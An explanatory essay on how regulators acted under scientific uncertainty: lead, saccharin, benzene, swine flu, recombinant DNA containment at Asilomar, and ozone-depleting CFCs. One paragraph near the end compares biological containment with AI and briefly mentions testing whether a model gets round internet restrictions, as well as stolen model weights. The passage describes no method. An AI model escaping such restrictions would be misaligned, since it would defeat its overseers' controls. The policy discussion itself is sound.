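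The surveys measured lead in blood, not illnesses, so they could not show how much harm the lead had done. Later research on children's development answered much of that question, and EPA's warning level of 40 now looks far too high. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention currently uses 3.5 micrograms per decilitre (nearly the same unit as EPA's) to identify children with unusually high exposure.

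### Saccharin, the false alarm

Congress had left officials almost no discretion over food additives that caused cancer. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to the food and drug law, barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any additive that caused cancer in people or animals at any dose. In 1977 Canadian government researchers reported bladder tumours in male rats fed a diet containing 5% saccharin, a far higher proportion than any person would eat. The FDA proposed a ban. Saccharin was then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, and people with diabetes and dieters protested.

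In November 1977 Congress suspended the saccharin ban for eighteen months, ordered further study and required a label warning that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. It then kept extending the suspension. Meanwhile, researchers found that very large doses of sodium saccharin make crystals form in rats' unusually concentrated urine. The crystals irritate the bladder lining, and tumours can develop as the lining keeps regrowing. Human urine has a different composition, and people do not form these crystals. The US National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of suspected human carcinogens in 2000, and Congress repealed the label requirement the same year.

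Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, classifies saccharin as a genuine false alarm. It reports a general scientific consensus, with a few dissenters, that saccharin does not affect people as it affects rats. It also defends the warning label as reasonable in 1977, because nobody could have known then that the rat was a special case. This seems right about the label, but it is less convincing as a defence of the ban, which would have deprived people of the only product of its kind because one species reacted to enormous doses.

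The alarm seems to have cost mostly money. Manufacturers had to print warnings and lost some customers, and laboratories spent years testing a harmless substance. Hansen and Tickner also point to a benefit, which is that the alarm encouraged companies to develop costlier sweeteners that cheap saccharin had discouraged. The damage was small mainly because Congress replaced the proposed ban with a cheaper warning label while research continued. Hansen and Tickner say that alternatives limited the damage, but American shoppers had no other calorie-free sweetener in 1977. Congress took 23 years to remove the label, which stayed in place after it was no longer justified.

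### Benzene and "significant risk"

Benzene is an industrial solvent and a component of petrol. By 1948 the evidence that high concentrations of benzene caused serious blood disorders was strong enough for Massachusetts to set a workplace limit of 35 parts per million (ppm). In 1969 the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates voluntary standards, adopted a limit of 10 ppm averaged over an eight-hour day. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made that limit compulsory in 1971. Lawyers called it a "consensus standard", where "consensus" meant agreement within a standards body. The limit was meant to prevent blood disorders other than cancer.

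In 1974 the research institute that advises OSHA wrote of a "distinct possibility" that benzene caused leukaemia, but recommended no change because all the known cases had followed very high exposures. By 1976 it called the proof "conclusive" and recommended the lowest possible limit, though it still had no data on how the risk varied with dose. In 1977 it reported at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among people who had worked in two Ohio factories in the 1940s. The report wrongly suggested that benzene levels there had generally been between zero and 15 ppm.

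OSHA cut the workplace limit for benzene from 10 ppm to 1 ppm in February 1978. Its policy was to presume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It therefore asked the public whether 1 ppm was feasible, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. Radiation regulators also assumed that no dose was safe, but they still estimated the risk at their limits, which OSHA's policy did not require.

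The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in July 1980 by five votes to four, with no majority opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, so OSHA had to find a "significant risk" of harm before it could tighten a standard. OSHA had shown that benzene caused leukaemia at high doses and then relied on assumptions about low ones. The court found the evidence of harm at 10 ppm "sketchy at best", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980). Scientists agreed that benzene was hazardous, but the rule depended on how large the risk was at the exposure levels of an ordinary factory.

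Stevens gave two examples to illustrate "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a glass of chlorinated water would plainly not be significant. A reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left the agency to decide where to draw the line between them.

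Three of the justices added that OSHA must show it was at least more likely than not that long-term exposure at 10 ppm presented a significant risk. A risk could be significant even if an exposed worker would probably not get leukaemia. They also said that OSHA did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty" and could use cautious assumptions about carcinogens if reputable scientific opinion supported them.

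Suppose scientists think there is a 40% chance that a solvent kills one worker in a hundred, and a 60% chance that it is harmless. The average risk is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, or four deaths per thousand workers, which is four times the level in Stevens's second example. Under the reasoning in *Ethyl*, the leaded petrol case, an agency could regulate the solvent, because it may balance a lower probability against a graver harm. Under the three justices' test it could not, because the solvent is more likely than not to be harmless. If further research raised the 40% to 51%, the agency could meet that test, although the expected number of deaths would rise by only about a quarter.

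Justice Lewis Powell, the fourth member of Stevens's group, thought the law also required OSHA to show that the costs of a rule bore a reasonable relation to its benefits. Justice William Rehnquist would have struck down part of the statute because Congress had not told OSHA how safe a workplace should be when no safe level was known. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote for the four dissenters, objected that workers would bear the burden of medical uncertainty. Stevens had acknowledged the danger at oral argument, where *Safety Law-Occupational Safety and Health-The Benzene Case* records that he told a lawyer, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result."

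In its new rule of 1987, OSHA estimated that 45 years of work at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, compared with about 10 at 1 ppm. It again set the limit at 1 ppm. The estimates were still extrapolated from heavier exposures, and experts still disagreed about how much benzene the Ohio workers had breathed, so OSHA had met the legal test without waiting for them to agree. Even at the new limit, the estimated risk was ten times Stevens's one in a thousand, because OSHA also had to consider what industry could achieve.

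The ruling delayed the limit by nine years. If OSHA's later estimates were roughly right, some workers died because of the delay. But in 1978 the agency could not say whether its rule would save hundreds of lives or none. If the court had accepted "no safe level" as sufficient proof, OSHA could have imposed the strictest feasible limit on every suspected carcinogen, however weak.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

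The philosopher Richard Rudner explained in 1953 why no single amount of evidence could suit all these cases. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, he argued, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more assurance that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

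Animal tests like the one for saccharin illustrate the point. Imagine that researchers give a chemical to 50 rats. Each rat has a 2% chance of developing a tumour without the chemical, and, if the chemical is harmful, a 10% chance with it. The researchers must decide in advance how many tumours will lead them to call the chemical harmful. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each kind of mistake:

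| Tumours required | Chance of condemning a harmless chemical | Chance of clearing a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 8% | 11% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 25% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 43% |

The best row can't be chosen from statistics alone, because the choice also depends on what the chemical is used for. Three tumours may be enough evidence against a food colouring with a dozen substitutes, while five may be too few against the only treatment for a fatal disease. Using more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but it takes time and money, and people continue to use the chemical in the meantime. By convention, scientists usually guard more carefully against calling a safe chemical harmful than against missing a harmful one. This suits a journal better than an agency, because a journal can wait for another study, while people can be harmed when an agency delays.

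The judges in *Ethyl* used similar reasoning. They accepted that EPA could compare the "relative risks of underprotection as compared to overprotection", a phrase from an earlier asbestos case. They also noted that uncontrolled differences between people are more likely to hide a real effect in a population survey than to create a false one, which was a reason to give more weight to the studies that found high lead levels than to those that did not.

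Rudner's critics replied that his argument lets values into science. In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let decision-makers weigh the consequences. This is attractive for regulation because politicians, whom voters can remove, would weigh children's health against jobs, rather than toxicologists, whom voters cannot remove.

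Rudner had anticipated this answer. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, and must still decide whether the evidence for that number is good enough. In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas added that scientists face such decisions long before anyone calculates a probability. She described how different groups of pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat liver, from a study of the pollutant dioxin. Someone has to classify each doubtful slide, and a tendency to call it a tumour leads to more false alarms but fewer missed hazards. Scientists could report every borderline judgement, but a regulator would then have to draw a conclusion from thousands of them.

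In Douglas's account, values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they may not count as evidence. A chemist, for example, may ask for more proof before clearing a pesticide because a mistake would poison farm workers, but she may not decide that the pesticide is dangerous because she dislikes its manufacturer.

The distinction is sound, but outsiders can't easily enforce it, because an expert who demands more proof out of worry about unnecessary closures looks much like one who demands it because a company pays him. It helps if someone accountable sets the standard of proof openly and in advance. Congress did this, not always clearly, when it wrote "will endanger" into one section of the Clean Air Act and "adverse effect" into another. People who demand scientific consensus before any rule are also making a value judgement, because they are in effect treating a false alarm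 as worse than a missed hazard.

### How often early rules were mistaken

If most early warnings were like the one about saccharin, a low standard of proof would be hard to defend. It is difficult to tell from histories whether they were, because authors choose their cases. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is a series on how governments responded to signs of danger, with volumes published in 2001 and 2013. The case studies in the first volume were all hazards that governments had neglected. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. A reader of that volume would naturally conclude that warnings are usually right, and a reader of a book about health scares would conclude the opposite.

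To fill this gap, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called overregulation or a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. High confidence meant 67% or more, following a scale from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. To judge each case, they relied first on international scientific panels, then on national ones, and on journal articles where no panel had reported.

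Only four cases passed. The full list divides as follows:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Besides saccharin, the false alarms were the US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, the FDA's long reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. The review undermines some of the critics' lists, which had counted ozone depletion and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner go further, concluding that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected hazards.

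The numbers do not support so broad a conclusion. The two largest groups and the false alarms make up 64 cases in which the main question was whether the suspected risk was real. The share of false alarms would be 6% (4 of 64) if all 32 uncertain cases eventually proved dangerous, and 56% (36 of 64) if they all proved harmless. Neither extreme is likely, but the review provides no way to tell where the true figure falls between them.

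Hansen and Tickner's definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because proving that something is harmless is usually more difficult than finding some sign of harm. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. They also exclude scares on which no regulator acted, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, even though it led some British parents to refuse the vaccine. This is reasonable in a study of regulation, but it leaves out some of the harm that false alarms cause.

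The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a sharper criticism in 2007, when an earlier version of the review appeared. He praised the idea of checking the record but argued that the reviewers had labelled risks as real even though nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he said, they had treated a disputed statistical association as a known cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a fact. One of the 28 "real" risks, for example, is the trace of benzene found in bottles of Perrier water. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that there were few false alarms.

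A better sample would include every health and safety rule that an agency issued in, say, 1975, rather than cases drawn from complaints. Researchers could then check what later studies showed about each hazard. They would still miss some mistakes. After a ban, few people are exposed to the substance and few researchers have a reason to study it, so a needless ban may never be discovered. Slow harms from permitted substances can also go unnoticed, as those from leaded petrol did for decades. The 88 cases show that several famous "false alarms" were not false, but they aren't a basis for estimating how often new false alarms will occur.

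The swine flu case also shows that experts can agree and still raise a false alarm. In early 1976 a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions, and several theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that another was due. President Ford called in the country's leading influenza experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. Some of them later said the meeting felt like a formality. Meanwhile, researchers in England had given the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. The researchers concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary.

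About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was more common among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme, which had cost over $100 million, and later paid $83 million in compensation. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was unreasonable given what scientists knew, but they criticise how officials handled disagreement. One member of the vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. According to some accounts, the head of the disease control agency and a few colleagues discussed the idea only during a break, and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people started falling ill.

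## Recombinant DNA: laboratory rules for a hazard nobody had observed, 1973 to 1982

By 1976, molecular biologists were writing safety rules for organisms that had made nobody ill, most of which did not yet exist. They had less evidence to work from than the experts who advised on swine flu that year, who had a virus and a dozen sick soldiers to study.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA cut from different organisms. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. The most common host was *Escherichia coli*, a species with many strains that live in the human gut. Researchers feared that an altered strain might leave the laboratory inside a worker, carrying a gene for a toxin, a gene for antibiotic resistance or DNA from a virus that causes tumours, and might then pass these genes to other bacteria.

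### From one experiment to a voluntary pause

The historian Yi (2025) traces the first alarm to a plan by Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, to put DNA from a monkey virus, SV40, into bacteria. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters, but millions of people had received it in contaminated early polio vaccines without any visible change in cancer rates. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object to putting such genes into a bacterium that grows in people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991). Donald Fredrickson issued the later laboratory rules as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research.

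A new enzyme soon made such experiments much easier, because it cut DNA so that the loose ends stuck to any other DNA cut the same way. In June 1973, at a Gordon Conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described using it to join two bacterial plasmids, small loops of DNA that each carried resistance to a different antibiotic. Two participants asked the chairs to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. Their letter, which *Science* published in September, warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

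The academy asked Berg to lead the committee. In July 1974 its members called on scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked NIH to draft guidelines and proposed an international meeting. It had no evidence that anyone had been harmed, but argued for waiting until researchers had either assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The pause disrupted little research, since it covered only some experiments and the meeting was seven months away.

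### How the scientists agreed at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, including 21 journalists, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Most of the others worked with recombinant DNA or planned to. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by telling participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

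Three working groups proposed rules for different kinds of DNA. The plasmid group wanted detailed restrictions. When Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted to having too little experience. The virus group thought that most experiments could go ahead under existing guidelines for moderately risky tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, wrote a minority report asking scientists also to wait for safer vectors, the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a cell. The next day the group unanimously supported an amended report that partly met his request by endorsing weakened vectors, in addition to secure laboratories, for the bacterial experiments.

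On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence, liability and the possibility that the Secretary of Labor could gain authority over their research. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened their resolve to reach their own agreement. The organisers wrote a provisional statement overnight and handed it out in the morning, with a deadline of noon. Berg wanted to avoid formal votes, but Sydney Brenner, another organiser, proposed a show of hands on whether work should resume with safeguards, and almost everyone was in favour. Participants then argued over wording and levels of precaution until the lunch bell, when Berg asked for a vote on the whole statement. Four or five people voted against it.

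Most of the dissenters did not want stricter rules. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without the plasmid group's restrictions. Joshua Lederberg worried that recommendations would harden into legislation. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, objected that he could not support a text without seeing its final wording. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky also recalled voting no.

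The participants at Asilomar agreed mainly on a precaution, although the conference has since become a standard example of scientists reaching consensus, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* observes. Nobody surveyed them on how likely they thought each harm was, so there is no way to know whether a typical supporter put the chance of an epidemic at one in a hundred or one in a billion. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* accepts that participants may differ in their assessments of the risks, and adds that few, if any, thought the work was free of risk. It recommends matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk, starting strict and adjusting as knowledge improves.

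### Two kinds of containment

NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. It then spent more than a year turning the statement into detailed guidelines. NIH (1976) announced them on 23 June 1976 and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including any that used DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or genes for very potent toxins. They also prohibited the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

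For permitted experiments, the guidelines combined physical containment, which keeps organisms in the laboratory, with biological containment, which makes them unlikely to survive outside it. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out the levels:

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice, as in a hospital laboratory |
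| P2 | P1, plus safety cabinets for work likely to release droplets |
| P3 | P2, plus air pressure lower than in the rest of the building, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through fitted gloves |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the gut, with standard plasmids or viruses to carry the DNA |
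| EK2 | A version weakened further by genetic changes, with laboratory tests of its survival |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

Scientists could weaken a strain by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, or by making it sensitive to sunlight and to bile in the gut. To test whether the system qualified as EK2, researchers put a recognisable gene on the DNA that carried the foreign fragment and kept the organisms under conditions meant to resemble the outside world. NIH required that the gene survive in no more than one case in 100 million.

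This test shows how the rules could work without an estimate of the hazard. Suppose *N* bacteria escape in an accident, a fraction *s* of them keep the foreign DNA alive, and each survivor has a probability *h* of starting an outbreak. When the result is small, the chance of an outbreak is roughly

$$N \times s \times h.$$

Physical containment reduces *N*, the number of organisms that escape, and biological containment reduces *s*, the chance that each one survives. Scientists disagreed about *h*, the chance that a survivor starts an outbreak, and could not measure it for organisms that nobody had made. But *h* is a probability, so it cannot be more than 1. If 1,000 bacteria escape from an EK2 experiment, the chance of an outbreak is at most 1,000 × 0.00000001, or 1 in 100,000, even if every survivor is certain to start one. People could accept that limit whether they thought the organisms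 were harmless or deadly.

The calculation has two weak points. A laboratory test may not reproduce conditions in a sewer or a sick person's gut, which is why the guidelines included EK3. The safety margin also shrinks quickly as spills get larger. Ten litres of a dense culture, at a billion bacteria per millilitre, contain 10 trillion bacteria, so about 100,000 could survive. The guidelines therefore prohibited volumes above ten litres when researchers knew that the recombinant DNA made a harmful product, though the committee could grant exceptions.

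### One experiment through the scheme

Suppose a researcher in 1977 wants to study a harmless chicken gene. The list of prohibited experiments doesn't include this work. Her simplest method is a "shotgun" experiment, in which she cuts up all the chicken's DNA, puts the fragments into bacteria and looks for the bacterium that has the right one. Since she can't know what else she has transferred, the guidelines require P3 and EK2.

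She can lower the required containment by producing evidence about her own experiment. If she first purifies the gene to 99% and shows that the sample contains no harmful genes, she may drop one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Alternatively, she can do the shotgun experiment at the higher level and isolate a colony of bacteria that all carry the same fragment. If she then studies it rigorously and finds good evidence that it is harmless, she may continue at P2 and EK1.

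She would have needed P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2, for monkey DNA. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977, so only P4 with EK2 was possible, and few P4 facilities existed. Frog DNA required only P2 with EK2.

The committee ranked these sources by argument rather than measured probability. DNA from primates seemed the most dangerous because it might include hidden viruses that infect people, or genes that would work in the human body. Embryos are less likely than adult animals to carry viruses, so the guidelines set lower containment levels for embryonic tissue from primates and cold-blooded vertebrates. Experiments with DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature also got lower levels, because they were unlikely to create a new combination.

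Such arguments can rank experiments, but they do not show where to draw the lines. British scientists wrote their own guidelines in 1976, which Singer found similar overall to NIH's. The British guidelines set somewhat stricter requirements for the lower levels of physical containment, but did not prohibit any experiment outright. Singer called the hazards "conjectural and speculative" and gave this as the reason for starting with high containment levels and lowering them only when substantial evidence justified it. NIH was required to reconsider its guidelines at least once a year.

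### Relaxing the rules

The first important evidence concerned *E. coli* K-12. At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague had presented experiments suggesting that this strain rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the meeting moved too fast for participants to absorb the point. In June 1977, specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to examine the strain more closely. Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that they agreed the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

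Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested the fear that bacteria carrying viral DNA could deliver a working virus to an animal. They put DNA from polyoma virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Polyoma readily infects mice, so the experiment had a good chance of causing an infection if bacteria could deliver the virus. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Some of the recombinant DNA could infect mice when the researchers extracted and injected it, but much less efficiently than the virus itself.

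This was reassuring, but it concerned one virus and one animal and could not rule out a surprise from a different combination. Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published the results in *Science* in March 1979, after NIH had made its first large revision, so the published papers gave more support to later changes. Fredrickson points out that the experiments that could settle the dispute at Asilomar were among those that people feared. Graded containment got round this by letting scientists carry out the riskiest permitted tests in a P4 laboratory.

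NIH issued the first revision on 22 December 1978, eighteen months after Falmouth. It lowered the required levels for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. During that time, the agency published two drafts, held two public meetings and sent the second draft to more than 2,500 people, 170 of whom replied. Eighteen months was a long wait for a laboratory ready to start work, but far shorter than the 23 years Congress took to remove the saccharin label.

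Later changes came faster, because the 1978 version allowed anyone to propose an amendment. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public, and an official then decided whether to accept the committee's advice. Talbot counts a revision roughly every three months up to 27 August 1982. By then NIH had exempted many more experiments, lowered the containment levels for most others and reduced the need for prior approval. In 1979 it also began a programme of experiments to assess the risks, so the rules did not depend entirely on evidence that emerged by chance.

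It helped that the rules were guidelines instead of legislation. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson insisted on guidelines partly because they were easier to revise. NIH could enforce them by withholding grants, and the other federal agencies that funded such research adopted them too. Congress considered sixteen bills in 1977, including proposals to extend the rules to industry, but passed none. From 1980 the guidelines included a section on voluntary compliance by companies, and many companies sent NIH details of their work.

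### Were the rules too strict, and who should have written them?

By 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of colonies carrying recombinant DNA, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. The early precautions might have prevented harm, so this alone does not show that they were unnecessary. The record after 1978 is better evidence, because NIH kept removing precautions while the number of experiments grew, and no epidemic followed. For ordinary work with K-12, the 1976 containment levels were almost certainly higher than necessary.

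The strict rules delayed some research, because scientists whose experiments required P3 or P4 had to build new facilities or compete for scarce ones. Watson and other critics thought this a heavy burden to impose for imaginary dangers. Fredrickson replies that it is unfair to judge the Asilomar participants by what later research found, and he seems right about this. In 1975 they did not know whether animal genes would work in bacteria, or how well altered bacteria would survive outdoors. They can be criticised for giving too little weight to what bacteriologists already knew about K-12, but their rule could be corrected, and NIH relaxed it within four years.

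Other critics objected that molecular biologists were judging their own field. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter to the Asilomar conference asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, argued that NIH had a conflict of interest because it both funded the research and regulated it. Kourilsky regretted that Berg had invited no ecologists who took a global view.

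NIH answered some of this by opening its meetings. It held a public hearing before issuing the 1976 rules, and in 1978 it enlarged the advisory committee, which had been mainly scientists, to 25 members, at least six of whom knew about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. A better reply came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1976. The council appointed a review board whose members, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Its members had no stake in resuming the work, yet they reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists who did.

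The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. They argued that a four-day meeting could settle only a narrow question, and that laboratory safety was the urgent one. This is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes an agreement about accidental escape for a judgement on the whole technology, because P4 cabinets don't stop a government from deliberately making a dangerous organism.

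### How far the likeness with AI holds

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, met at Asilomar to discuss the long-term future of AI, with the 1975 conference in mind. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, held a conference there that produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The institute quoted them in its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The principles are broad statements of aims and values and have no counterpart to P1 or EK2. The capability thresholds in some AI developers' safety frameworks are closer to the 1976 scheme, because they require stronger safeguards as a system's abilities grow.

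In 1975 a single conference at Asilomar could include many of the people who could do the experiments, and they knew one another. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so they could hold a similar meeting, but it would leave out the many people who adapt released models. The scientists at Asilomar also had a reason to compromise, because they had stopped some of their work and wanted to resume it. Competing AI companies that have not stopped their work have less reason to agree.

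The NIH guidelines did not have the force of law, but an agency could make the researchers it funded comply (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Public funding therefore gave NIH a power over academic biologists that governments lack over privately funded AI companies. These companies are closer to the biotechnology firms, which NIH could only invite to take part.

The comparison with AI is weakest on containment. A microbiologist could put a weakened strain in conditions like those outside the laboratory, count the survivors and compare the result with the EK2 limit of one in 100 million. AI developers can restrict a model's access to the internet and test whether it gets round the restrictions, but they have no agreed measure of escape that would produce a figure acceptable to people who disagree about the danger. EK2 also has no obvious equivalent for a model whose files have been stolen,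 because the copy will run on any suitable computer.

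## The ozone layer: a treaty signed while estimates were still moving, 1974 to 1990

NIH could relax its rules on recombinant DNA because scientists could test the riskiest organisms in a sealed laboratory, but nobody could test the ozone layer that way. Governments negotiating over ozone in the 1980s relied on computer models whose estimates kept changing. In September 1987 they signed a treaty to cut production of certain chemicals, although scientists had not yet detected any global loss of ozone.

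Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, between about 12 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. The chemicals suspected of destroying ozone were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam because they were cheap, stable and neither toxic nor flammable. Benedick (2005) recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that CFCs had passed the customary safety tests, but that nobody had thought to consider the stratosphere. Richard Benedick was the treaty's chief American negotiator and also wrote a history of it, *Ozone Diplomacy*.

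### How chlorine destroys ozone

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where CFCs go. The gases barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the ultraviolet light that could break them apart does not reach the lower atmosphere. Over several years they drift upwards. Above about 20 kilometres, stronger ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it up when it meets a free oxygen atom:

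$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

Together the reactions turn an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react again, so a few parts per billion of chlorine can reduce ozone that is about a thousand times more abundant.

The chain stops when a chlorine atom reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone. Hydroxyl, a molecular fragment, can later free the chlorine. The damage each chlorine atom does therefore depends on how much hydroxyl the stratosphere contains and how fast air carries gases up and down. Chemists knew the amount of hydroxyl only roughly in 1974, and forecasts of ozone loss changed as researchers improved such figures.

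CFCs also accumulate. Molina and Rowland estimated that they last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Suppose factories release an amount *E* each year, and the atmosphere destroys a fraction 1/*T* of its stock *M*, where *T* is the lifetime in years. The stock stops growing when losses equal emissions:

$$\frac{M}{T} = E, \quad \text{so} \quad M = ET.$$

In 1974 the atmosphere held about five years' worth of CFC production. At constant production, the stock would grow to 40 to 150 years' worth, or 8 to 30 times as much. Chlorine would therefore keep rising for decades even if production were frozen.

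### The first rules and the moving estimates

The chemical industry replied that the science was uncertain. According to Third Bit's blog post *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), DuPont, a leading producer, promised in 1975 to give up CFCs, but only after scientists worldwide had reached a consensus and regulators had taken action. The post's author presumes that the company never expected this to happen.

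American agencies acted sooner. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported Molina and Rowland's hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation. The next month two agencies proposed phasing out CFCs in aerosols anyway, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had turned down an environmental group in 1975 for lack of evidence. Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* reports that in November 1976 the commission granted the group's petition for a ban on CFC sprays in products such as household cleaners. The US aerosol ban followed in October 1978.

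Spray cans were an easy place to start because manufacturers could use another propellant or a pump, so a ban was worth its cost even if the chance of harm was fairly small. Benedick says that publicity between 1976 and 1978 caused the American market for CFC sprays to collapse before any government regulation. The ban did not cover refrigerators and electronics, which were harder to change.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) recorded that Sweden also banned most CFC aerosols, but that the European Economic Community agreed only to stop increasing production of the two main CFCs and to use less of them in sprays.

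Meanwhile, the Academy kept revising its estimate of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it went on using CFCs. The first two figures in the table come from Jacobs (1980), *New assessments of ozone depletion*, and the others come from NJIT.

| Date | Academy's estimate of eventual loss | Policy step |
|---|---|---|
| September 1976 | 7.5% | |
| October 1978 | | US ban on CFC aerosols |
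| November 1979 | 16.5% | |
| March 1982 | 5–9% | |
| February 1984 | 2–4% | |
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention, with no limits on CFCs |
| September 1987 | | Montreal Protocol, with binding cuts |

Governments agreed on binding cuts three and a half years after the Academy published its lowest estimate. If they had simply followed the estimates, they would have acted most firmly around 1979 and lost interest by 1984. Critics had some reason to distrust the numbers. When the Academy doubled its estimate in 1979, a British government report called the significance of such estimates doubtful because scientists understood so little about ozone depletion.

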